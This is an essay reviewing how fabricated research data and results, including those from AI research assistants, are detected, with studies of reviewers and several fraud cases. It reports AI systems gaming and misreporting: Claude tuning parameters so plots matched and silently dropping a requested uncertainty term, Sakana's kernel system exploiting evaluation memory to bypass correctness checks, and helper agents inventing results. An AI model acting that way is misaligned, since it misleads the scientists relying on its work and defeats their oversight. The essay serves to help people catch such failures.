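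Matthias Wjst argued in a blog post, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?*, that a credible dataset was much harder to make than *Nature*'s report implied, though some commentators thought such forgery would soon be easy. He later joined the original researchers for a larger test, *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4o generated 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. The datasets failed 103 of 304 checks (34%). Their flaws included wrongly calculated ages, first visits at weekends, repetitive last digits and, again, almost no correlation between related measurements.

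The team then made 12 more datasets designed to pass the checks. These failed only 14 of 304 checks (4.6%), and four of the 12 passed as authentic. Checks that catch careless forgeries can therefore miss data fabricated to pass them. The figures cover only fabricated datasets, so they don't show how many checks a genuine trial would fail.

Several studies have since tested synthetic data that nobody meant to pass off as real. *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's Thesis* (2025) used two OpenAI models to invent research data and found the result credible, although several variables had unrealistic distributions on closer inspection. Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, compared surgical data from GPT-4o with a real database. The data became much more realistic when the model received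 summary statistics from real patients, but the study did not examine relationships between variables in depth.

Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated Synthetic Rehabilitation Data*. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash the averages, ranges and standard deviations for 1,000 real hip-fracture patients, but not the correlations between variables. Each model then invented 1,000 patients, with instructions to make those relationships clinically plausible.

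| Model | Average error in the means, in standard deviations | Average error in the correlations | Largest error in a correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.164 | 0.090 | 0.411 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.027 | 0.113 | 0.713 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.262 |

Two genuine random samples of 1,000 patients from the same population would differ by about 0.04 on average in each correlation, so the errors here are two to three times what chance would produce. Gemini's averages were nearly perfect, but its correlations were no more accurate than GPT's. A reviewer would still need patient-level data and a comparable real population to detect errors of this size, since correlations at another hospital might differ just as much. Each model had only one attempt, so the differences between them may not be repeatable.

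Synthetic measurements can also agree with theory too exactly. *The Novelty Horizon, H_N* (Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua, 2026) compared real measurements of a short circuit with data from scripts written by a language model. The synthetic voltages, currents and resistances fitted Ohm's law to within about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is no more than a computer's rounding error. The real measurements typically deviated from it by about 0.006 ohms, because every instrument adds noise.

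An exact fit is suspicious only if the researchers claim to have measured voltage, current and resistance. Many would measure only voltage and current and calculate the resistance, which makes the fit exact by definition. Kimuya and colleagues conclude that language models cannot generate valid data for truly new experiments, but one small circuit experiment is far too little evidence for that.

### Tables in AI-written papers

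Reviewers of machine-learning papers often have no raw data and must judge the tables. *TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) presents a detector for this situation. The researchers collected 1,012 recent human-written papers on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with text) and had GPT-4o write 976 fabricated ones on similar topics. GPT-4o worked from the abstracts of real papers but ran no experiments, so every result was invented.

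TAB-AUDIT is based on the idea that a language model can imitate the headings of a results table more easily than the numbers. It measures this difference with perplexity, which shows how poorly a language model predicts a piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. An older model such as GPT-2 scores the table once with the numbers hidden and once with only the digits. If the digits are far less predictable than the headings, the table has a high mismatch.

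The detector also uses the shape of the table and simple properties of its numbers. GPT-4o's tables were too tidy. On average, 42% of their columns rose or fell without interruption, compared with 19% in human papers, and the tables repeated values more often. Rows in human tables more often included a number that was the difference between two others, such as when a row lists a baseline, a new score and the improvement.

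Huang and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to classify papers from these features. On papers not used in training, it caught 93.3% of the GPT-4o fabrications and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human papers. They then tested it on 197 papers fabricated by GPT-5.2, a newer model not used in training. At the same false-positive rate, it caught only 21.8%, or about 43 papers.

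The AUROC fell much less, from 0.987 to 0.883. GPT-5.2's papers still tended to look more suspicious than human ones, but most no longer crossed the threshold. A simpler version of the detector caught 89.8% of GPT-5.2's papers in a supplementary test, but also flagged 14.9% of the human ones.

The mismatch between headings and numbers contributed less than the paper's framing suggests. With GPT-2 as the scorer, the mismatch alone had an AUROC of 0.637 and caught 14.4% of the GPT-4o papers. Table shape alone, such as the number of rows and columns, reached 0.963 and caught 85.1%. All the fabricated papers came from one writing procedure with a fixed template, so the detector probably learned largely what that procedure's tables look like. This would also explain why it did much worse on another model.

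A more serious problem for anyone supervising an AI research assistant is that every AI-written paper in the test was fabricated and every human paper was presumed genuine. The detector could therefore succeed by recognising AI authorship. Nothing in the experiment shows that it could distinguish a fabricated table from one in which an assistant had neatly laid out real results. (Three doctoral students who judged 50 of the tables by eye managed an AUROC of only 0.66, but they too were asked to separate AI tables from human ones.)

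### Fabrications that nobody has found

All these experiments measure detection of known fabrications. Crone's retracted articles are real cases, but they were all caught, some perhaps because their effects were unbelievably large. Fabricated articles with modest effects may still be in the literature, and a few may even be among the control articles. The true sensitivity of the effect-size check could therefore be well below 53%.

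A false-positive rate measured on one set of papers also may not apply to another. Huang and colleagues ran TAB-AUDIT on 1,469 papers from a leading conference on language technology, and it flagged 17, or 1.2%. At the earlier test's false-positive rate of 5.4%, it would have flagged about 79 even if every paper were genuine. The rate was evidently much lower for these papers, and nobody knows whether any of the 17 contains invented results.

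Larger audits of real research also lack an independent record of which studies are genuine. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* (2026) describes one in which editors of the journal *Anaesthesia* examined patient-level data from 153 submitted trials and judged that 44% contained false data and 26% contained fabricated data. These figures suggest that the problem may be far more common than retractions imply, but they depend on the editors' judgement.

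The fabrication in these experiments also differs from what AI research assistants usually do. Hartgerink's volunteers and the language models invented complete sets of results. An assistant may run most of a project properly and make up only the part that failed, which leaves a few false numbers among many real ones. TAB-AUDIT would be poorly suited to a paper with this mix, because it scores each feature by its median across all the tables, and one invented table among several genuine ones would barely change that median.

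## How good are experts at noticing that a result is wrong?

The statistical checks work only on certain kinds of numbers, and most also need genuine data for comparison. Without these, a reviewer has to rely on judgement. In the 1990s, journals began measuring how good that judgement is.

### Errors planted in manuscripts

In *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) sent an emergency-medicine journal's reviewers a manuscript about a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, containing ten major and 13 minor deliberate errors. The 203 who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

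Godlee, Gale and Martyn ran a similar test at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, and reported it the same year. They added eight weaknesses to a paper, and 221 reviewers found an average of two. The journal's former editor later wrote that nobody had found more than five. One of the reviewers objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that he had deliberately listed only three of the paper's fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the editors wanted them. A low count can therefore mean that a reviewer stopped early. Stopping early is reasonable when deciding only whether to publish, but a supervisor deciding which numbers are safe to use needs the full list.

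The largest test also took place at the *BMJ*. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) analysed a trial in which 607 reviewers received three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor methodological errors. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

Several reviewers together should do better. If each has a 0.3 probability of finding each error, independently of the others, three reviewers will together find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³), or about six of the nine. Real panels probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same things. In all three papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared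 with less than 40% of the other reviewers.

Training helped reviewers find slightly more errors, but only briefly. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) compared a workshop and a self-taught course with no training. On the next paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13, but six months later the advantage had disappeared. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials of training, mentoring and feedback with 616 reviewers. It found no effect on the quality of their reports, although results varied too much between trials to rule out a modest one.

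The trained reviewers also recommended rejection more often (92% and 84%, compared with 76%). They may have become better at finding errors or just harsher. The trial cannot separate these explanations because every test paper contained serious errors, so it measured sensitivity but not the false-positive rate.

Planted errors in a paper's methods are easier to find than most fabricated results, because the evidence is in the text. The AI reviewers at Agents4Science had to find false numbers and missed most of them.

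### When can a reviewer trust a hunch?

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and others whose snap decisions were often excellent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how the two psychologists set out to explore their disagreement about expert intuition and found that they mostly agreed.

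"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) treats skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of a pattern stored in memory. Such intuition develops only when the environment is regular enough for the available cues to predict what happens, and the person gets plenty of practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some detect a dangerous infection before blood tests do, and later tests show whether they were right. Long-range political forecasting lacks that regularity, and experienced experts do no better at it than ordinary newspaper readers.

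Reviewers of AI-written research have some reliable cues, such as a score higher than mislabelled data should allow. But many fabricated results look ordinary, and the cues may change with each new model. TAB-AUDIT did much worse on papers from a newer model, and reviewers' sense of what fabricated work looks like could become outdated just as quickly.

Feedback is an even bigger problem, because peer reviewers seldom learn whether the numbers they accepted were real. Finding out can take a long time. *PaperBench* (2025), a benchmark in which AI agents try to replicate published research, reports that human experts needed tens of hours per paper to grade the attempts. A supervisor with access to the result files can sometimes get an answer in minutes, so they have a better chance of developing skill.

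That works only if the supervisor also checks results that look normal. Suppose 20 of an assistant's 100 results are false, and only five of those 20 look odd. A supervisor who investigates only odd-looking results will find those five, never learn about the other 15, and come to believe that false results generally look odd. Kahneman and Klein call environments that teach the wrong lesson in this way "wicked". Their example is a physician who predicted which patients would develop typhoid and then felt their tongues without washing his hands, which made the predictions come true.

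*Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts, which would give them some of the feedback they lack. For AI research, the test manuscripts would have to include sound papers and be replaced as the models change.

Feeling certain about a judgment is a poor substitute for feedback on whether it was right. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends more on how well the pieces of information agree than on how good they are. This is a problem when an assistant has invented a dataset and calculated every table and figure from it, because the tables and figures will all agree.

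Skill in one part of a job may not carry over to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of auditors, who can be expert in hard data such as unpaid invoices but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Their evidence for this is a personal communication from another researcher. A scientist may likewise understand a field very well but be unable to tell whether anyone took the reported measurements.

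### Predicting what an experiment will show

A reviewer who calls a result implausible is predicting what the experiment should have found. Researchers are reasonably good at predicting whether a published finding will replicate, meaning that a new team will find the effect again in new data. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics. Prediction markets, where researchers traded bets on the outcomes, were right 73% of the time, and averaged survey answers were right 71% of the time.

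Laypeople can also predict, to some extent, which findings will replicate. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict whether 27 social-science studies would replicate. They were right 59% of the time from a plain description, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was. This suggests that part of the experts' advantage comes from reading the statistics, though the comparison is rough because the sets of studies differed and the expert figures combine many people's forecasts. A failure to replicate is only weak evidence of fabrication, since honest findings often fail too.

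BrainBench, a test of neuroscience knowledge, comes closer to the reviewer's task. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took abstracts from a neuroscience journal and changed the result in a copy of each, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The background and methods stayed the same. The 171 neuroscientists included in the analysis picked the real abstract 63.4% of the time, and even the answers with the highest self-rated expertise were right 66.2% of the time. Fifteen language models averaged 81.4%.

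The models chose whichever version had the lower perplexity. They did much worse when they saw only the altered passages, so they must have used information from the rest of the abstract. But they may not have reasoned as a neuroscientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench, which suggests that general pattern learning is enough to do well on the test.

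Experts and models also found different questions hard. The correlation between how difficult questions were for humans and for models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues report that combining human and model judgements works better than using either alone, so a second opinion from a model could help a reviewer even if neither is very reliable.

People do much worse when they don't have two answers to choose from. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) includes 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, some multiple-choice and others requiring a number or an explanation. Experts got about 20% right, and the models got between 14% and 26%.

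The experts did know which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable, while the models stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. So an expert's surprise at a result deserves much more weight if the expert would have called the outcome predictable beforehand. BrainBench also found that confident experts were right more often, so confidence is somewhat useful for predicting experiments, even though Kahneman and Klein warn against relying on it.

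In AI research, expert predictions look worse. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, recruited 25 natural language processing researchers to compare 45 pairs of competing ideas from published papers. Five researchers judged each pair, and the majority picked the idea that had performed better only 48.9% of the time. The team also trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a paper search, and it scored 64.4%.

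Taking only the best expert on each topic raised the human score to 60.0%, but the team inflated this score by using the same answers to identify the best experts. If five people guessed at random on nine pairs, the best of them would on average get about 69% right. However, the team describes the pairs as a challenging subset, and with only 45 pairs the standard error is about 7.5 percentage points, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to show.

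When an assistant reports that its new method beat an old one, a reviewer's feeling that the old one should have won therefore seems to be very weak evidence that the result is false.

### Telling AI-made work from real work

Several experiments have asked experts to recognise AI-made abstracts and images. Gao, Howard and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 50 abstracts from the titles of real medical papers and mixed them with the originals. Reviewers who knew that some abstracts were generated recognised 68% of the generated ones but wrongly suspected 14% of the real ones. They said the task was surprisingly difficult and described the abstracts they suspected as vaguer and more formulaic.

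In *Experts fail to reliably detect AI-generated histological data*, Hartung, Reuter and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people to tell AI-generated microscope images of tissue from real ones. Those with experience of such images classified about 70% correctly, and those without it about 55%, which is barely better than guessing.

Both experiments used generators that are now several years old, so experts would probably find current output harder to recognise. The doctoral students who judged GPT-4o's invented tables by eye also did little better than chance.

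Recognising that an image is AI-generated can directly expose a fabrication, because a generated picture of tissue does not show a real patient's tissue. Recognising AI output helps much less with text and tables, because the supervisor already knows that the assistant wrote them.

### Two papers judged by people who had studied the same question

The reviewers in most of these studies were ordinary members of their fields. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used reviewers who had spent months on the exact question. They gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished conference submissions, then had researchers who had written those submissions review its results. They call this a shadow evaluation because the agent follows the original study without seeing it.

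One question was whether personality traits of a language model can be measured and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other asked for a detector that warns when a model for tabular data is losing accuracy because the data have changed. In the main runs, the agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each paper. David Africa gave the paper on personality traits 2 out of 6, and Viet Nguyen gave the one on detection 1 out of 6. Both were confident in their scores. Their reviews show what they noticed and what gave it away:

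| Paper | Fault | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A few failed attempts became a claim that no such method could work | The conclusion went far beyond the experiments |
| Detection | The recommended detector was not new | Nguyen knew two earlier papers that contained it |
| Detection | The rule for raising an alarm was unclear | A main section and an appendix described it differently |
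| Detection | The detector worked poorly on real changes in data | Its AUROC fell from 0.76 on synthetic changes to 0.60 on real ones |
| Traits | The five main traits looked hand-picked | The results did not extend to ten traits |
| Traits | The main measure was potentially circular | It counted typical words in models trained on text full of those words |
| Traits | A necessary control was missing | Africa knew which comparison the claim required |

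Unlike most reviewers, Nguyen had also worked on the same problem. He knew from experience that the signals the agent tried do not work, so he could confirm that part of the paper.

All these faults concern reasoning, design or originality. Neither author reported a fabricated number, but there may have been none to find. Kirgis and colleagues searched the code and logs and found five cases in which helper agents had invented or misreported results, all of which the main agent had caught before the final draft. The evaluation therefore shows that experts can recognise weak research, but not whether they would have noticed false results.

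The two authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Africa remarked in passing that the agent's paper missed the point of his. Ordinary reviewing is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same submissions to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

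AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human authors. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but it listed the serious faults among many trivial ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The human experts also judged which faults were fatal.

Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues also asked 12 collaborators what would go wrong. Ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. Nine expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, but they solved nearly all their technical problems. Seven expected selective reporting, but the search of the logs found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. A reviewer who shared these expectations would have looked for dishonest reporting, although the main problem was poor judgement.

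### Polished writing and fading attention

An impressive presentation can mislead experts. Wen and colleagues looked separately at pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had performed worse, and found that the complexity often misled the human judges. Their trained model was not misled in the same way. But they did not test the same idea written with more or less mathematics, so something else about those pairs could have contributed to the judges' errors.

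Fluent prose might have a similar effect, but the papers in the shadow evaluations were hard to read. Africa found the writing so dense and hedged that it often obscured what the agent had done, and Nguyen could not quickly tell which details mattered. Both still rejected the papers, but they read them much more closely than most reviewers would. In the *BMJ* training trial, a review took just under two hours on average.

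Reviewers may also become less attentive when the assistant is usually right. Kahneman and Klein describe automation bias, the tendency of operators to become more passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. The research they cite, from 1999 and 2000, long predates AI research assistants, but a supervisor who reviews a batch of mostly correct results every morning is in a similar position.

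There is less evidence about fatigue among reviewers. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites a finding that reviewers' performance declines with time. Fatigue may be one reason, but reviewers may also become busier or less interested as their careers advance.

### Which judgements beat chance?

Experts beat chance at several of these tasks, but seldom by much:

| Judgement | Experts right | Guessing |
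|---|---|---|
| Will this finding replicate? (pooled forecasts) | 71–73% | 50% |
| Is this tissue image real? | About 70% | 50% |
| Which of two neuroscience abstracts is real? | 63.4% | 50% |
| Which of two AI research ideas worked better? (majority of five) | 48.9% | 50% |

The BrainBench figure gives a rough estimate of how useful such judgement would be in practice. Choosing correctly between a real and an altered result 63.4% of the time corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63. The estimate assumes that experts' suspicion of real results and of altered ones follows two bell curves of equal width. A reviewer who accepted a false-positive rate of 10% would then catch about 21% of the altered results. If a fifth of all results were false, only about 35% of those the reviewer flagged would be false. A reviewer as accurate as the language models would catch about 49% of altered results at the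 same false-positive rate.

Experts may do worse than this on AI-written papers. The altered abstracts reversed a study's main finding, so experts could check the result against their knowledge of the brain. Such knowledge is much less useful when an assistant reports 84% and the true figure is 79%, and none of these experiments measured how often experts notice that kind of error.

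## What gave away the fabrications that were caught?

Experts do poorly at judging an unfamiliar result from its description alone. The people who caught the fabrications described here usually had something to compare the result with, such as another graph, an existing survey or a calculation of their own. Many also had a reason to keep looking after their first doubt.

### Four human cases

Jan Hendrik Schön, a physicist at Bell Labs, reported a rapid series of breakthroughs around 2000 with transistors and superconductors made from organic materials. Other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce them. In spring 2002, the physicists Lydia Sohn and Paul McEuen noticed that graphs from different experiments contained the same noise. Noise is random, so two different devices could not have produced the same pattern. Schön said he had submitted a wrong graph by mistake, but McEuen kept finding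 more matches. Bell Labs appointed an outside committee, which asked for the raw data and learned that Schön had deleted most of the files and kept no proper laboratory notebooks. After about four months, the committee found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations it examined. By then, some of the papers had been in print for more than two years.

Diederik Stapel, the Dutch social psychologist, often gave his colleagues and doctoral students finished datasets from experiments he said he had arranged. The experiments rarely failed. Three young researchers at Tilburg University became suspicious and gathered evidence for months. Some of the datasets contained identical rows of scores, as if someone had copied one participant's answers and presented them as another's. The researchers reported Stapel in August 2011, and he soon confessed.

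Committees at three universities examined Stapel's work until November 2012. Willem Levelt, who chaired one of them, counted 55 fraudulent papers among 137 publications, and another ten with serious evidence of fraud. The fraud spanned Stapel's whole career, according to Univers' *Levelt* (2012), and the committees blamed a research culture in which criticism had failed.

In December 2014, Michael LaCour, a political science student, published a study in *Science* reporting that a short conversation with a gay canvasser could change people's views on same-sex marriage for months. His participants barely changed their answers when asked to rate a group from 0 to 100, which was suspicious because people often give quite different numbers a few weeks apart.

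David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wanted to run a study similar to LaCour's and could not get nearly as many people to respond. Together with Peter Aronow, they found that LaCour's first round of ratings almost exactly matched the distribution in an existing national survey, and that the later rounds looked like the first with a little normally distributed noise added. The company that had supposedly collected the data knew nothing about the project. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow published their report five months after the study came out, and *Science* retracted the study nine days later. LaCour stood by his findings but could not produce the original data.

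The most recent of the four cases is a paper about AI. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, released it in late 2024. It described a company giving an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory. Two leading economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised it, and major newspapers covered it. Every result pointed the same way. The paper reported that the scientists discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and built 17% more prototypes, and that the new materials were better and more original. It even reported that layoffs fell mostly on the scientists with the weakest judgement, which fit its argument.

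The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* explains why the study looked wrong to someone trained in materials science. Very few companies have as many people discovering materials as the study described, or spread them so evenly over fields as different as metals and biomaterials. It is unclear why such a company would run a large randomised trial on its own staff and hand the data to a first-year student. The study also measured how new each material was by comparing the positions of its atoms with those in known materials. This calculation is difficult even for specialists, and its results for a metal alloy and a polymer are not comparable. The resulting graph closely resembled one in a study of new drugs that the paper cited.

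Reviewers could spot some of the errors without any knowledge of materials. One table marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is only 1.86 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.06. The statcheck program would probably have missed this because it skips most tables.

Acemoglu and Autor first heard doubts in January 2025, when a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked how the technology worked. The scientist had never heard of such a laboratory. MIT held a confidential review and announced in May that it had no confidence in the data or the paper. It did not publish its findings, so outsiders still can't tell whether any part of the experiment took place.

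The author wrote this account, in which the warning signs seem obvious, after MIT's announcement. Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist, read the paper when it came out and questioned some of its methods. According to a reader's comment on The BS Detector, he still called it fascinating and was impressed by what turned out to be one of the main warning signs, that one student had managed such a wide-ranging study at what must be a major company.

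### A physics calculation with Claude

In March 2026, Anthropic published an unusually detailed account by Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, of catching fabrications by an AI research assistant. He had supervised Claude Opus 4.5 for two weeks in December 2025 on a calculation about the strong nuclear force. The calculation involved the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide. The usual approximations break down at a kink in the C-parameter's distribution, and the aim was to correct the prediction there. Schwartz deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. He gave Claude only written instructions and did not edit any files.

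By the end of the third day, Claude had written a professional-looking 20-page draft, with plots in which theory and simulation agreed closely. Schwartz then read it carefully and asked Claude to check that it included all the results from Claude's own notes. Claude reported that a formula in the paper was wrong. When Schwartz questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude replied that it had masked a problem instead of solving it. Further questions revealed that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match.

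Claude fixed these errors, and after a couple more days, repeated requests to look for mistakes turned up nothing new. Schwartz also had it draw the prediction with an uncertainty band, which shows how far the prediction moves when physicists vary certain arbitrary choices in the approximation. He had asked for three kinds of variation: "hard" (for the initial collision), jet (for the jets of particles) and "soft" (for the low-energy radiation). Claude decided that the hard variation was too large and left it out, then decided that the curve was not smooth enough and adjusted that too.

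In an invented example, the hard variation is 8% and the other two are 4% and 3%. If they combine like independent errors, the full band is ±√(8² + 4² + 3²), or about ±9.4%. Without the hard variation, it is ±5%, so the prediction looks almost twice as precise, and nothing in the plot shows why. Schwartz says that the plots were too good, but the correct plot in the final paper looks similar to the false one. The false plot's neatness was therefore a reason to check it, but looking at it more carefully could not have shown whether it was correct.

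Checks based on the physics each exposed bugs in the equations or the code. One tests whether the final prediction is independent of an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce when they split a calculation into parts. Each part depends on the scale, but these dependences must cancel. Another check expands the new formula as a series and compares its first terms with the results of simpler calculations. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run, but Claude then spent only about five minutes on each.

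Some of Claude's checks were worthless. When Schwartz asked it to confirm that its formulas had the correct expansion, it wrote several documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. Elsewhere, it had replaced a complicated formula with a known result multiplied by a correction factor. When that factor is 1, the product automatically equals the known result, so the agreement doesn't show whether the formula is right.

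Schwartz also asked GPT and Gemini to check detailed versions of the calculations. He considered it a good sign when all three models agreed, but he still found a few places where all of them had missed terms.

The worst error was in the paper's central formula, which appears at the beginning. The formula splits the prediction into separate factors for the collision, the jets and the soft radiation, and every later result depends on it. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice the error immediately because the formula looked natural, and he then needed hours to confirm that the jet factor was wrong.

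Schwartz does not say how he spent those hours, but there are clear reasons the problem took so long to confirm. Claude had derived the later results from the same formula, so their agreement with it was not evidence that the formula was correct. There was also no published answer to compare it with, since the correct formula was new and became the paper's main contribution. Someone had to work out whether the physics of the jets was the same as in the system Claude had copied from. Once Schwartz told Claude to derive that part again from first principles, it got the formula right.

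Getting the results right took about a week in all. Schwartz estimates that the project would have taken him three to five months alone, so he saved time even with the checking. A supervisor who knew less about the field might have stopped after the first few days, when Claude could find no more errors.

### Programs that seemed a hundred times faster

In February 2025, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind The AI Scientist, announced the AI CUDA Engineer. The system writes kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and improves them over many rounds by keeping and combining the fastest versions. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports the company's claim that these kernels often ran 10 to 100 times faster than common operations in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Gains of that size are suspicious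 because the code behind those operations is already well optimised and the hardware limits how much faster it can get.

Sakana had published its kernels, so outsiders could run them. One user measured a threefold slowdown. *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* quotes Lucas Beyer, an OpenAI researcher, who found a subtle mistake in the original code. He added that the company should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave wildly different results.

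Sakana issued a correction within days. In the text, reproduced in *AI CUDA Engineer*, the company thanked an outside tester known as main_horse and explained that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let it avoid the check for correct answers in a number of cases. The system could also exploit weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised and said it would revise its paper.

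Sakana had caught a trick of this kind before the announcement. Halfacree mentions that the company discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. To test a kernel, an evaluation program typically runs the original code, runs the new kernel and compares the two outputs. If the kernel can read the original answer from memory, it passes the comparison without doing the calculation and appears extremely fast. Sakana evidently found and fixed this trick without discovering the others.

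In the revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their framework on 200 tasks from the same benchmark and got an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 times when they excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. In some tasks, the correct output hardly changed when the random inputs did, so a kernel could pass without doing the full computation. The benchmark also tested each task on only one configuration of inputs, so a kernel that worked only for that configuration could pass.

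In Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha puts the likely real gain at 10% to 100%, and the revised average of 49% falls within that range. The problem extends beyond Sakana's system. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later benchmark for AI-written kernels, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total, after its automated checks detected exploits.

### Three more cases from the people who caught them

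*Claude the scientist(?)* describes a 2026 study of typing errors that the neuroscientist Mike X Cohen carried out with Claude, using a public dataset from 168,000 people. Claude reported that people held a key down for about 85 milliseconds less before making a mistake. Cohen looked at the full distribution of times instead of the summary curves and found that the median had barely changed. A small group of unusual events, caused by the mechanics of keyboards, had produced nearly all of the difference. For example, if one event in ten changes by 850 milliseconds and the rest don't change, the average changes by 85 milliseconds.

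The figures and the explanation come from a statement by Claude Opus 4.8 at the end of Cohen's article, although Cohen also describes the problem with averages and medians. When he first raised his concerns, Claude twice gave confident but wrong explanations. The statement also mentions a correlation of −0.93 that Cohen considered too good and probably true by definition.

A correlation can be true by definition if one quantity is part of the other. If A and B are unrelated and A's standard deviation is 2.5 times B's, the correlation between A and B − A is −2.5/√(2.5² + 1), or about −0.93. A reviewer can find this problem by asking how the assistant calculated each variable.

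Cohen does not say how long individual checks took. He is not sure Claude made the research any faster, given all the checking and re-analysis. Schwartz is far more enthusiastic about the time he saved, but each describes a single project.

In *The Safeguards Have to Run* (2026), Christopher Meiklejohn describes having an autonomous research program learn to tell whether two recordings of the rock band Goose were performances of the same song. The program reported a clean separation between training and test data, but it had divided pairs of recordings at random, so the same recording could appear in one pair during training and in another during the test. If each recording belongs to ten pairs and 80% of all pairs go into training, a recording in a test pair has only about a one in two million chance (0.2⁹) of being new to the program. When Meiklejohn corrected this data leakage, the reported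 performance fell.

A bigger failure emerged when Meiklejohn asked the program to test its detector for open-ended improvisation on 44 performances it had not used to set the cutoffs. Six were too short to analyse. In the other 38, the detector repeatedly mistook changes within the written parts of songs for improvisation, because it treated everything except the first and last 90 seconds as improvised.

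Meiklejohn started again on 30 April with written rules against both mistakes, but stopped on 6 May after the same 90-second assumption spread through the new analyses. By then, the program had also used 22 of the 25 recordings he had reserved for a final test. Meiklejohn says in *Science at LLM Speed* (2026) that he had already described the first detector on a public webpage and shown it to two friends. He holds a doctorate in computer systems and understood the need for separate test data, but the polished reports made the errors harder to notice.

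The third case is a faulty argument that physicist Steve Hsu published in *Physics Letters B* in 2025. The article, whose main idea came from GPT-5, proposed a way to test whether nonlinear versions of quantum theory are compatible with relativity. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* describes how he has one model propose ideas and a second model check them. Hsu warned that even experts can miss the mistakes such models make.

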